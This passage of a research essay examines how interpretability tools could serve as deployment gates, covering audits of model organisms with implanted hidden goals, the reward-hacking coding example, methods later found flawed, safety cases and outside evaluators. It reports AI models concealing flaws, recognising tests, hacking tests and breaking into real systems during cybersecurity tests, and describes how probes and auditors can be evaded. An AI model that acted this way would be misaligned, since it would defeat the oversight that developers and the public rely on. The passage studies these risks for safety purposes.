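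$$0.95^{59} \approx 0.05, \qquad 0.99^{299} \approx 0.05.$$

So even if the agent makes no mistakes, the team needs 59 flawed models and 299 sound ones to support the two claims with 95% confidence, and more if it makes any. Training that many models mostly takes computing power, but finding 299 that are known to be sound is harder. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the quirks their base model already had, so an auditor might report a real problem that nobody had implanted and be marked wrong.

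The calculation also assumes that the test models resemble those the gate will be used on. In *AuditBench*, results depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. An investigator agent examined each model many times with different sets of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses named the behaviour. For the same 14 behaviours, its average success rate across the sets of tools was 51.3% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, and 22.2% on models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training.

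Interpretability tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on the models trained more strongly against confessing. The best tool overall had no access to the model's internals. It generated many varied openings for the model to continue, and raised the success rate from 35.5% to 58.0%.

A good tool did not always help the agent that used it. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that worked only on the given tests. A sparse autoencoder turned up a useful clue, a feature about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent went on to ask general questions about puzzles and coding. Testing the tool alone would have given too favourable a result. A gate therefore has to rely on testing the tool and the agent together, and may need new tests whenever a newer model replaces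 the agent.

### Do implanted flaws resemble natural ones?

A safety gate is meant to catch flaws that nobody implanted. These may arise gradually from a mixture of training data, in a model more capable than any the method has been tested on. If they leave different traces from implanted flaws, a method could pass every test on model organisms and still miss them.

There is good evidence that implanted flaws can be unrealistically easy to find. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They recorded each model's activations on unrelated text and subtracted those of the original model. An agent could work out what the extra training had been about from the difference alone. The signal was strong enough to mask the traces of ordinary chat training. Training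 on varied data with many objectives would presumably leave much weaker and more scattered traces.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters how the same flaw is implanted in a model. They gave small models one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. One method imitated natural development by working the quirk into the data for a stage of the model's original training. They also made copies by training a clean model of a different type on a quirky model's ordinary answers. They then looked for the quirk with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

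| How the model got its quirk | How often the oracle revealed it |
|---|---|
| Direct training, average of all methods | 41.1% |
| Direct training, with the quirk worked into an original training stage | 10.8% |
| Copying a model trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Copying a model trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Copying a model trained on pairs of better and worse answers | 5.6% |

A developer who tested the oracle only on directly trained models would have expected it to find about 40% of quirks, but on some of the copies it found only about 5%. The order of the training data made little difference, so this gap isn't just noise between runs. The oracle could also compare each model with a version that did not have the quirk, an advantage that auditors of a new frontier model may lack.

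Other results make it less certain that natural flaws are harder to find. Minder and colleagues recommended mixing unrelated data into training to make model organisms more realistic. Szablewski and colleagues tried this in eight comparisons with the oracle. The quirk became clearly harder to find in two, became easier in two, and stayed about as hard in four.

Implanting a flaw can also damage the model in ways that hide the flaw. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models with the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate activations into words. The tool revealed the quirk more clearly in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). For that tool, a healthy model with a natural flaw might therefore be easier to examine than a damaged model organism. Wang and colleagues then built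 models with biases in medical reasoning, and the relationship varied with the bias. Models with a racial bias revealed more of it if they had kept more of their medical accuracy, while models with a gender bias revealed less if they had kept more of their chat quality.

Researchers have also used interpretability to find properties that nobody implanted, such as the awareness of being tested in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. These cases show that a method can work on a natural property of a frontier model. Researchers can't calculate a catch rate from them, because nobody knows what the methods missed.

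On balance, catch rates from today's model organisms are probably too optimistic, at least for methods that compare a model with an earlier version of itself, but it is unclear by how much. Szablewski and colleagues worked with models of about a billion parameters that had easily described quirks. Such models are very different from a capable model with a reason to hide its goals.

Developers would narrow the gap by testing each method on models built in many different ways, including some they did not know about while designing it. Copied models supply hard cases with little effort. Wang and colleagues also suggest repairing model organisms by averaging their weights with those of the original model. In one example, averaging kept 80% of the change from training. The model showed its bias as often as before, while its accuracy and reasoning style moved back towards the original model's.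 But they warn that developers could start optimising for the measures of realism, just as agents optimise for explanation scores.

Szablewski and colleagues expect flaws introduced earlier in training to be harder to detect. Testing this on a large model would mean repeating much of its training, which could take months and be hard to fit between rounds of validation. A team could build the same model organism at several sizes and see whether agents detect the flaw less often as the models get larger. The results would give some idea of what to expect from a stronger model, though the trend might not continue.

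The most direct test would use natural flaws that have already been found by other means. If users discover that a released model misbehaves, researchers can run the method on a checkpoint from before the discovery, without telling the agent what to look for. This takes little time once the flaw is known, but researchers can't control when flaws are discovered. Flaws collected this way would also mostly be ones that show up in behaviour, which a gate could catch without interpretability.

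## How long earlier interpretability methods stood before their flaws were found

Researchers have shown before that promising interpretability methods published by others did less than people thought. The time from a method's publication to the discovery of its flaws gives a rough idea of how long validation takes when nobody organises it. In five well-known cases, it ranged from three months to almost five years. In each case, the inventors had published evidence that their method worked.

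### Tests that waited for an idea

A saliency map marks which pixels in an image mattered most to a classifier. In December 2013, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman computed such maps in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* by measuring how much the score for a class such as "dog" would change if each pixel changed slightly. They tested the maps by using them to locate objects in photographs. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner of that year's competition, a respectable result because the winner had trained on the objects' positions and their network had not. Many variants followed, and people often judged them by whether the pictures looked sensible.

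*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, October 2018) tested whether the maps depended on the model at all. The researchers replaced a network's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and recomputed the maps. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. A map that explains what a model has learned should change in both tests. Maps from guided backpropagation, one of the later variants, stayed the same however much of the network was randomised, and looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no model. Simonyan's plain gradient maps passed both tests. The family of methods therefore went without such a test for the 58 months between the two papers, but the variants that failed had stood for less time because they were introduced later.

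Researchers already had the technical means to randomise a network's weights in 2014. The idea of shuffling the labels came from a study of how networks memorise, which did not involve saliency maps.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) became popular after two papers in September and October 2023, but they were hard to test because there was no ground truth. Google DeepMind's team got around this by testing them on detecting harmful requests, a task that can be described without mentioning interpretability. The team published its negative results on 26 March 2025, 18 months after the first paper (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025, *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*).

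A linear probe trained directly on the activations was nearly perfect, even on requests disguised with jailbreaks it had never seen. A probe using one sparse autoencoder feature could not fit even the training examples. A probe using about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Smith and colleagues gave sparse autoencoders lower priority but kept using them to explore puzzling behaviour and find faults in datasets.

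Other papers report similarly poor results for sparse autoencoders. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found no consistent advantage over strong simple methods. They had published a more favourable version first, and explained in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that their results had become "substantially more negative" within a few months. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the autoencoders recovered only 9% of the known features in an artificial set-up.

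Sparse autoencoders do find some concepts that experts recognize, though. *SAE-Audit* (2026) compared individual features with 167 medical concepts that experts had marked in descriptions of clinical trials. Sparse autoencoder features detected 58 of the concepts reasonably well, a random dictionary of the same size detected 19, and single neurons detected 5.

### Tests that waited for someone to run them

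*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, February 2022) described a way to find where a model stores a fact. The researchers gave the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and scrambled its representation of the words "Space Needle" so that it no longer predicted "Seattle". Then they restored the original activations one location at a time and measured how much of the answer's probability came back. Restoring middle-layer activations at the last token of the subject's name had a large effect. The researchers could also make the model place the Space Needle in Paris by rewriting weights in one of these layers. This seemed to confirm that they had found the right location.

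Eleven months later, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested 652 facts individually. Edits did not work best in the layers that tracing pointed to, as would be expected if tracing finds where a fact is stored. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well an edit worked, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. Edits worked very well in almost every layer the researchers tried, including layers where the fact did not appear to be stored, so a successful edit is poor evidence that the fact is stored in the edited layer. Hase and colleagues did not conclude that tracing is useless, since it may still show where a model carries information.

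This result matters for more than factual knowledge, because researchers often check an explanation by intervening on the component it names. If intervening elsewhere would have worked as well, the check supports the explanation much less than it seems to. Hase and colleagues needed no new technology to run the comparison. They used the dataset and editing method that Meng's team had released, but looked at individual facts instead of comparing averages as the earlier work had.

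The next case took only four months. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata et al.), published on 9 May 2023, presented explanations that GPT-4 had written for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. An explanation's score measured how accurately GPT-4 could use it to predict the neuron's activity on ten texts. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly, which left open whether the best ones could be trusted.

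In September 2023, Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 explanations that had scored at least 0.8 (*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*). They wrote sentences that should activate each neuron if its explanation was right, and searched for other text that activated it. The neurons responded to only 64% of the text that fit their explanations, and the explanations covered only 50% of the text that activated the neurons. They also swapped neurons' values between inputs and found no evidence that the neurons played the causal role that the explanations implied.

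The original score missed these errors because it used only the five texts that activated the neuron most and five random texts. For example, if a neuron responds only to "2000", the explanation "the years 2000 and 2001" is half wrong. It can still get a perfect score, because those ten texts will hardly ever include "2001".

### Activation oracles

The most recent case is still unsettled. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, December 2025) introduced the question-answering tool that Szablewski and colleagues later used to look for implanted quirks. The oracles matched or beat the best existing method on three of four auditing tasks. On one of these, they identified a model's secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool.

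By March 2026, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda had tried the oracles on other safety tasks and found them of little use (*Current activation oracles are hard to use*). The answers were often too vague to be wrong, and requests for specifics produced made-up details. The conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, explains that an oracle can also appear to succeed by reconstructing the nearby text and answering from it, though anyone could answer from that text without looking inside the model.

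Part of this criticism did not hold up. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, found that the oracles tended to answer "No" whatever the question. On a test for sycophancy, an oracle was right only half the time, but its confidence in "Yes" separated sycophantic cases from the others with a score of 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Bauer and colleagues also trained oracles that were less vague and invented less, but described the gains in capability as marginal. A month later, *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) described a new flaw. Researchers hoped to produce specialist auditors by training oracles on the activations of models that were hiding a word, but the oracles developed blind spots for the hidden concepts.

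The released oracles have not clearly helped interpretability agents reach the right conclusions overall, though better oracles may. In February, Sheshadri and colleagues found that an oracle helped with 8 of 14 implanted behaviours. In one group of models that opposed AI regulation, the agent identified the behaviour in 14 of 16 runs with an oracle and in 1 of 16 without. Two tools that did not use the model's internals reached 15. In August, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested agents on a benchmark about explaining models' behaviour and reported no gain from oracles, sparse autoencoders or the natural language autoencoders that had helped agents in an earlier audit. The agents' scores changed by between −0.012 and +0.004 on the same 0-to-1 scale, and none of the changes was distinguishable from zero.

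### What the intervals support

| Method | Published | Critical test | Interval | What the test waited for | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | December 2013 | October 2018 | 58 months | An idea | Plain gradient maps |
| Tracing as a guide to editing facts | February 2022 | January 2023 | 11 months | Someone to compare fact by fact | The edits, and tracing for other purposes |
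| GPT-4's explanations of neurons | May 2023 | September 2023 | 4 months | Someone to test the best ones | Explanations as hypotheses |
| Sparse autoencoders as a safety tool | September 2023 | March 2025 | 18 months | A task with checkable answers | Use in exploration and debugging |
| Activation oracles | December 2025 | March 2026 (August for agents) | 3 months (8 for agents) | Someone to try other tasks | Still in dispute |

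The median is 11 months, whichever date one uses for the oracles. The invented example in the first section allowed nine months for validation. A company that simply waited nine months after publication and then adopted each method that still looked sound would have adopted three of the five before anyone published the critical test. Waiting a year would have reduced this to two.

Deliberate testing should find flaws faster than waiting for them to surface. For most of each interval, probably nobody was working on the test that exposed the flaw. A team assigned to break the method could start on the day of publication. The neuron explanations, the editing method and the oracles were all public, so agents might have run the critical tests within days.

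Agents would find flaws like those in saliency maps and sparse autoencoders sooner only if they thought of the right test. Once someone has thought of a test, reusing it takes little effort. *SAE-Audit*, for example, included the random dictionary as a routine comparison, in the spirit of the 2018 randomisation tests. A library of such tests would let agents check a new method for every known kind of flaw at once. It would not help much with a new kind of flaw. The 58 months show that such a flaw can take years to find, although a much larger research workforce would probably take less time today.

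Tests can also be wrong. Three years after the saliency tests, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the test results depended on the task. When images contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object and passed. The first assessment of the oracles needed correction after three months, and Kantamneni's team revised its own results on sparse autoencoders. A validation plan therefore needs time to check the tests as well as the method, which adds at least one more round.

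Five cases are too few for a forecast, and they are not a representative sample. The table covers only methods whose flaws someone has exposed, and adding methods with undiscovered flaws would make the typical interval longer. This selection also explains part of the apparent acceleration from 58 months to three, because a method from December 2025 could appear only if someone found a flaw within a year. The cases are famous too, and famous methods attract critics sooner than obscure ones. The table could have included others, such as crosscoders (relatives of the sparse autoencoder), which showed false differences between models.

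On the other hand, the field is small. Been Kim, a researcher at Google, co-wrote the critical tests of both saliency maps and fact editing, and Neel Nanda co-wrote those of sparse autoencoders and the March test of the oracles. With so few people checking methods, how long a flaw goes unnoticed depends largely on what they happen to be working on. Agents would relieve much of this shortage.

### Methods that have kept passing

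Linear probes have the best record. According to Barez and colleagues, research with probes flourished between 2016 and 2019, and probes have since performed well against newer methods. They beat sparse autoencoders in Google DeepMind's tests. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) monitored how AI agents decide to use tools, and probes on raw activations again beat probes on autoencoder features on every reported measure for two models. Bauer and colleagues could not get oracles to consistently outperform simple probes, even after training the oracles for the specific tasks.

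Plain gradient maps passed both the 2018 tests and the modified 2021 tests. This shows that the maps respond to what a model has learned, but not that they are correct, and nobody knows what a correct map would look like.

Probes have lasted partly because researchers use them to claim only that the activations contain a piece of information, which they can check directly on new labelled examples. But researchers cannot train a probe to detect a flaw that nobody has thought to label. Labels for hidden goals have to come mostly from model organisms, so even probing, the method with the best record, depends on how closely implanted flaws resemble natural ones.

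## Convincing the people who decide

Suppose the probe for hidden goals has passed every test and now flags a model that a company plans to release next month. The people who decide on the release did not build the probe, and some may not know what an activation is. $A$ is the time until they accept this kind of evidence.

A finding is most likely to determine whether a model is released if the company has said beforehand which result would stop the release, the decision-makers understand the evidence, someone independent has checked it, and someone has the authority to stop the release.

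The threshold has to be set first because people can explain away almost any result once a release date is near. For the probe, it might be a score above which the model isn't used until investigators find the cause. People can still disagree about whether a model has crossed a written threshold. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes since its previous report. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, assessed the section on automated research in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

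A board member can do little with the fact that one direction in a middle layer is unusually active. They can do more with a probe's result and its error rate, for example that the probe flagged this model but only 1% of sound models in blind tests. Natural language autoencoders produce descriptions that are even easier to read, but their training does not directly reward truth, so these descriptions may not be the most reliable evidence.

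### Who can stop a model

Apart from some legal duties, the decision in late 2026 mostly belongs to the company that built the model. Its leaders apply a safety policy that the company wrote and can rewrite. Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, for instance, dropped unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if the company cannot give enough assurance about risk. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Nathan Calvin, a public critic of Anthropic, objected to the change and that Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility. OpenAI says that outside tests supplement the evaluations it runs under its own Preparedness Framework.

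The White House Accord on Super Intelligence gives boards and outside auditors a larger part. President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use;
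- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

None of these layers is a deployment gate, because none ties a particular finding to a decision not to use a model. The accord is also voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other", as Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to aim for a first meeting of the board committee by 31 January 2027. But they set no deadline for the auditors to finish, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model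 safety’*.

The US government tests some models itself. In May it signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, so that officials could understand security risks before the models reached the market (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). The government's AI safety centre is an independent division of the Commerce Department, but the White House recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). That might get worrying results to powerful people sooner, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to trust reassuring results.

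### A warning that triggers more work

How much decision-makers must accept about a finding depends on how they want to use it. Using it as a warning requires them to accept the least. If a probe gives a strange reading, a research lead can assign someone to investigate the same day, and a false alarm wastes a few days of work. The board does not need to understand the method or know what share of real problems it catches.

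In 2026, one overlooked incident led Anthropic to expand a search of its transcripts over 3,000 times within weeks, although the warning came from the transcripts themselves and not from interpretability. On 30 July the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. In August, staff assembling transcripts to share with METR noticed some that the scan had missed, and these contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first pass picked out, and the search found nothing else as serious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) appeared on 9 September.

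Interpretability has a similar role in OpenAI's new arrangements with outside assessors. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will place researchers inside OpenAI to help with "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment", according to terms Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Their findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make safety improvements, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. The work may well quickly make OpenAI's models safer, but it does not give Goodfire a say in whether OpenAI uses the models.

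### One support in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A developer can argue that a model could not cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it, or that it would not try. The eight claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* include all three kinds of argument. Interpretability matters most for the third kind, because a model that intended harm could still behave well in tests.

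Anthropic rates unnoticed severe misalignment across all contexts "very unlikely", based on four claims that are each weaker than that rating. Two of them, including the alignment assessment, make such misalignment "unlikely", and the other two make it only "somewhat unlikely". If the conclusion is wrong, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would mitigate the resulting catastrophic harm.

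Several moderate supports can justify a strong conclusion if they do not all fail for the same reason. Let $o$ be the odds that a model has a certain flaw before anyone tests it, $d$ the share of flawed models that a method catches, and $e$ the share of sound models that it falsely flags. If the method finds nothing, the odds become

$$o \times \frac{1-d}{1-e}.$$

Suppose the chance of a flaw is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. If a method that catches two-thirds of flaws and hardly ever gives a false alarm finds nothing, the odds fall to a third of what they were. If three independent methods of this quality find nothing, the odds fall to 1 to 243, a chance of about 0.4%. But if a shared weakness makes all three miss the same flaws, they count as only one method, and the chance is still about 3.6%.

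The most obvious shared weakness is that the model may recognise tests, and Anthropic acknowledges in its report that this may be more common than it believes. Interpretability evidence is valuable here because it does not depend on what the model says, so even a mediocre method could contribute a lot. Proving that such a method works is also feasible. Catching eight flawed models out of eight would be enough to support a catch rate of at least two-thirds with 95% confidence, provided that the test models resemble the real one, because a method with a catch rate of exactly two-thirds would catch all eight less than 5% of the time.

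### The main ground for calling a model safe

Interpretability has to meet a much higher standard if it is the only evidence. To bring the same 10% chance down to 0.1%, a method that gives no false alarms would have to catch about 99.1% of flaws. To support that figure with 95% confidence, it would have to catch the flaw in about 330 flawed models in a row. Training that many may be feasible, but the catch rate might not hold for flaws that arise naturally.

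In November 2024, Anthropic published *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*. ASL-4 is a level in the company's safety policy, and the sketches concern a hypothetical future model that would need much stronger safety arguments than the models of the time. One sketch used interpretability to argue that the model was not reasoning deceptively. Another relied on control measures, which limit what a misaligned model could do, and the third on an analysis of the behaviour that training had rewarded.

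An argument of the first kind has several premises, and researchers would need to establish each one separately. The features they can see must include the ones that matter for deception. They must know which of these features indicate deception rather than, say, a story about a liar. The features must also stay readable in a new model and on tasks unlike the test cases. If any premise fails, a monitor that detects no deception is very little evidence that there is none. A few months later, sparse autoencoders, the usual source of such features, did worse than simple probes at detecting harmful requests, which made the first premise look weaker.

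Anthropic has since been more cautious. In August 2026, interpretability contributed only to its alignment assessment. OpenAI's plans are similar. Apollo Research, another of OpenAI's assessors, will examine whether training encouraged models to work against their developers, whether strong tests bring out such behaviour, whether it has occurred during internal use, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Interpretability could help especially with the last question, but Apollo could probably address all four mainly with training records, tests and the models' written reasoning.

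### Why it is easier to block a model than to clear one

When the method does raise an alarm, the odds of a flaw become

$$o \times \frac{d}{e}.$$

If a method catches two-thirds of flaws and has a false-alarm rate of 1%, an alarm raises the chance of a flaw from 10% to about 88%, while a clean result lowers it only to 3.6%. Most boards would probably want to hold back a model with an 88% chance of a severe flaw. A 3.6% chance of a catastrophic flaw is still far too high to be reassuring.

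The 88% figure depends on the low false-alarm rate, which takes about 300 sound models to establish. If the method falsely flagged 20% of sound models, an alarm would raise the chance of a flaw only to about 27%. But investigators can look for the flaw that the alarm points to, and if they get the model to misbehave, the method's error rates no longer matter. A clean result gives them nothing comparable to follow up. The three cybersecurity incidents that Anthropic found in July were real regardless of the scan's quality, but the lack of flags on the other transcripts turned out to be misleading.

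Evidence that blocks a model is easier to accept on its merits, but companies have a commercial incentive to resist it. A company that blocks a model immediately loses revenue and perhaps its lead, while a wrongly cleared model may do no harm for months. Executives may therefore examine alarms much more critically than clean results. They could also treat an alarm as a fault to train away, in which case the model might learn to avoid the probe and keep the flaw. A company may accept evidence that blocks a model only if it agreed to the threshold before it had a model ready to release.

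### Outside evaluators

Independent checking would help with both kinds of evidence, but no standard exists for a rigorous audit of a frontier model, as Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (*Scientific American*, September 2026). Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors primarily need access to people, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. He also thinks an audit team must have the same roles as the development team. If so, interpretability evidence needs auditors who are themselves interpretability researchers, and the field does not have many.

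Anthropic has responded by bringing evaluators inside the company. Amodei promised this on 12 September. On 15 October, the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team access similar to employees'. It wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does, and it requires them to hold no equity in the company. Six METR staff now work in its offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, as Boero (2026) points out in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require them to redact sensitive information.

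METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of this evidence was open to several interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on points where experts might well disagree. Interpretability would probably raise the same problem, because a detailed account of a frontier model's internals could reveal how its developer trained it.

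OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. It will set its own priorities within the agreed access. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September.

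Some critics think evaluators should not be embedded at all. Chiodo expects them to make friends at staff drinks and then find it hard to criticise the company. Lilian Edwards, a law professor whom Krywko also interviewed, called it "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that such ties would disqualify a financial auditor. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and points out that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it gives METR.

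METR's published work looks independent. After reviewing the argument about automated research in Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) expected the company to revise the public version. It later contradicted Anthropic on the early warning threshold. The objection about authority still stands, because METR can publish its disagreement but cannot stop a model. METR also agreed with Anthropic that the risk from the July models was low. Nobody yet knows how well the arrangement would work if METR's finding threatened a major release.

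Embedding might affect the models' behaviour too. In August, Transluce reported that when frontier models believed they were talking to employees of AI companies, their answers tended to be more cautious and their reasoning longer and more critical. The effects were small on average, but newer models no longer reveal in their written reasoning that they have recognised someone. An evaluator who works through company tools may look like an employee to the model, which is another reason to want evidence from its internals.

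### How long a review takes

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports give some measured delays.

| What METR reviewed | Date of the document | Date of the review | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 February 2026 | 12 March 2026 | 29 days |
| August *Risk Report*, section on misalignment | 14 August 2026 | 20 October 2026 | 67 days |
| August *Risk Report*, section on automated research | 14 August 2026 | 5 November 2026 | 83 days |

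The intervals run between publications, except the first, which starts from the version of the sabotage report that METR (2026) reviewed. They include time for other work and for Anthropic's checks before publication, so the reviews themselves may have taken much less time.

The review of 20 October concerned the section on misalignment, where interpretability contributes to the argument. Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", as the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) described their assessment as relatively lightweight and based it entirely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. In Mowshowitz's summary, METR questioned the method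 but affirmed that the risk was low.

It took 67 days to publish a light check of an argument that Anthropic had already written out in full. The reviewers did not rerun experiments or examine the models, which they would have to do if the argument rested mainly on an interpretability finding. Reviews can come earlier, though. On 22 September, within those 67 days, METR published a summary of its pre-deployment evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, although outside testers often get only a short time with a model.

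Setting up the checks also takes time. Anthropic took 54 days to get from Amodei's pledge to METR's assessment of 5 November, and OpenAI took 65 days to get from Altman's pledge to the agreements. If Apollo's four months began when it signed, they will end in mid-March 2027, about six months after the pledge. The invented example in the first section also allowed six months for acceptance, which now looks reasonable for a company that starts from nothing and wants more than a warning.

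Much of that time is needed only once and can overlap with validation, because evaluators can start working inside a company before a method is ready. METR has also begun to assess whole companies periodically instead of waiting for releases. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating companies gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. With evaluators and access already in place, getting a well-tested probe accepted as supporting evidence in a safety case might take weeks. Relying on it as the main evidence would take longer, because the decision-makers would also have to agree on an acceptable chance of missing a flaw. Medicine took years to settle a similar question about indirect evidence.

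## How drug regulators came to accept surrogate endpoints

Doctors prescribe blood pressure drugs largely to prevent strokes, but a company can get a new one approved by showing that it lowers blood pressure. Many trials of different drugs have found that lowering blood pressure reduces the risk of stroke, so regulators accept it as a *surrogate endpoint*, a measurement used in place of the outcome that matters to patients. Between 2010 and 2012, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved 45% of new drugs on the basis of a surrogate endpoint, according to its *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development*.

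A deployment gate that relied on interpretability would make a similar substitution. Decision-makers care whether the model will do harm, but they can't wait to find out, so they would rely on a measurement of its internals. Drug regulators have decades of experience with when such substitutions work and how long it takes to accept them.

### Three classes of surrogate

The FDA divides surrogates into three classes by the strength of their evidence. Researchers are still evaluating whether a *candidate* surrogate predicts any benefit, so a company can't yet use it to win approval for a drug. A *reasonably likely* surrogate has a strong scientific rationale but too little clinical data to validate it. It can support accelerated approval, which the FDA grants to drugs for serious diseases on condition that the company runs further trials to confirm the benefit. A *validated* surrogate has a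 clear mechanism and strong clinical data, so it can support traditional approval, which doesn't depend on later confirmation.

Deciding which class a surrogate belongs to takes judgement. At a meeting covered in Pink Sheet's *‘No Simple Formula’*, FDA official Peter Stein described the many kinds of evidence the agency weighs, and some other panellists wanted the FDA to be more open about its reasoning.

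### What a surrogate has to predict

A surrogate endpoint needs more than a strong correlation with the true outcome. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter standard, that a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate should also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, describe this as the first formal standard.

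Write $Z$ for the treatment, $S$ for the surrogate and $Y$ for the outcome. Researchers usually check four conditions, as *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression* does for multiple sclerosis:

1. The treatment affects the outcome: $P(Y \mid Z) \neq P(Y)$.
2. The treatment affects the surrogate: $P(S \mid Z) \neq P(S)$.
3. The surrogate and the outcome are related: $P(Y \mid S) \neq P(Y)$.
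4. Once the surrogate is known, the treatment adds no information about the outcome: $P(Y \mid S, Z) = P(Y \mid S)$.

The fourth condition is by far the hardest to meet. For blood pressure to satisfy it perfectly, a drug's whole effect on strokes would have to show up in blood pressure. Two patients with the same blood pressure would then have the same risk of stroke, even if only one of them had reached it with the drug.

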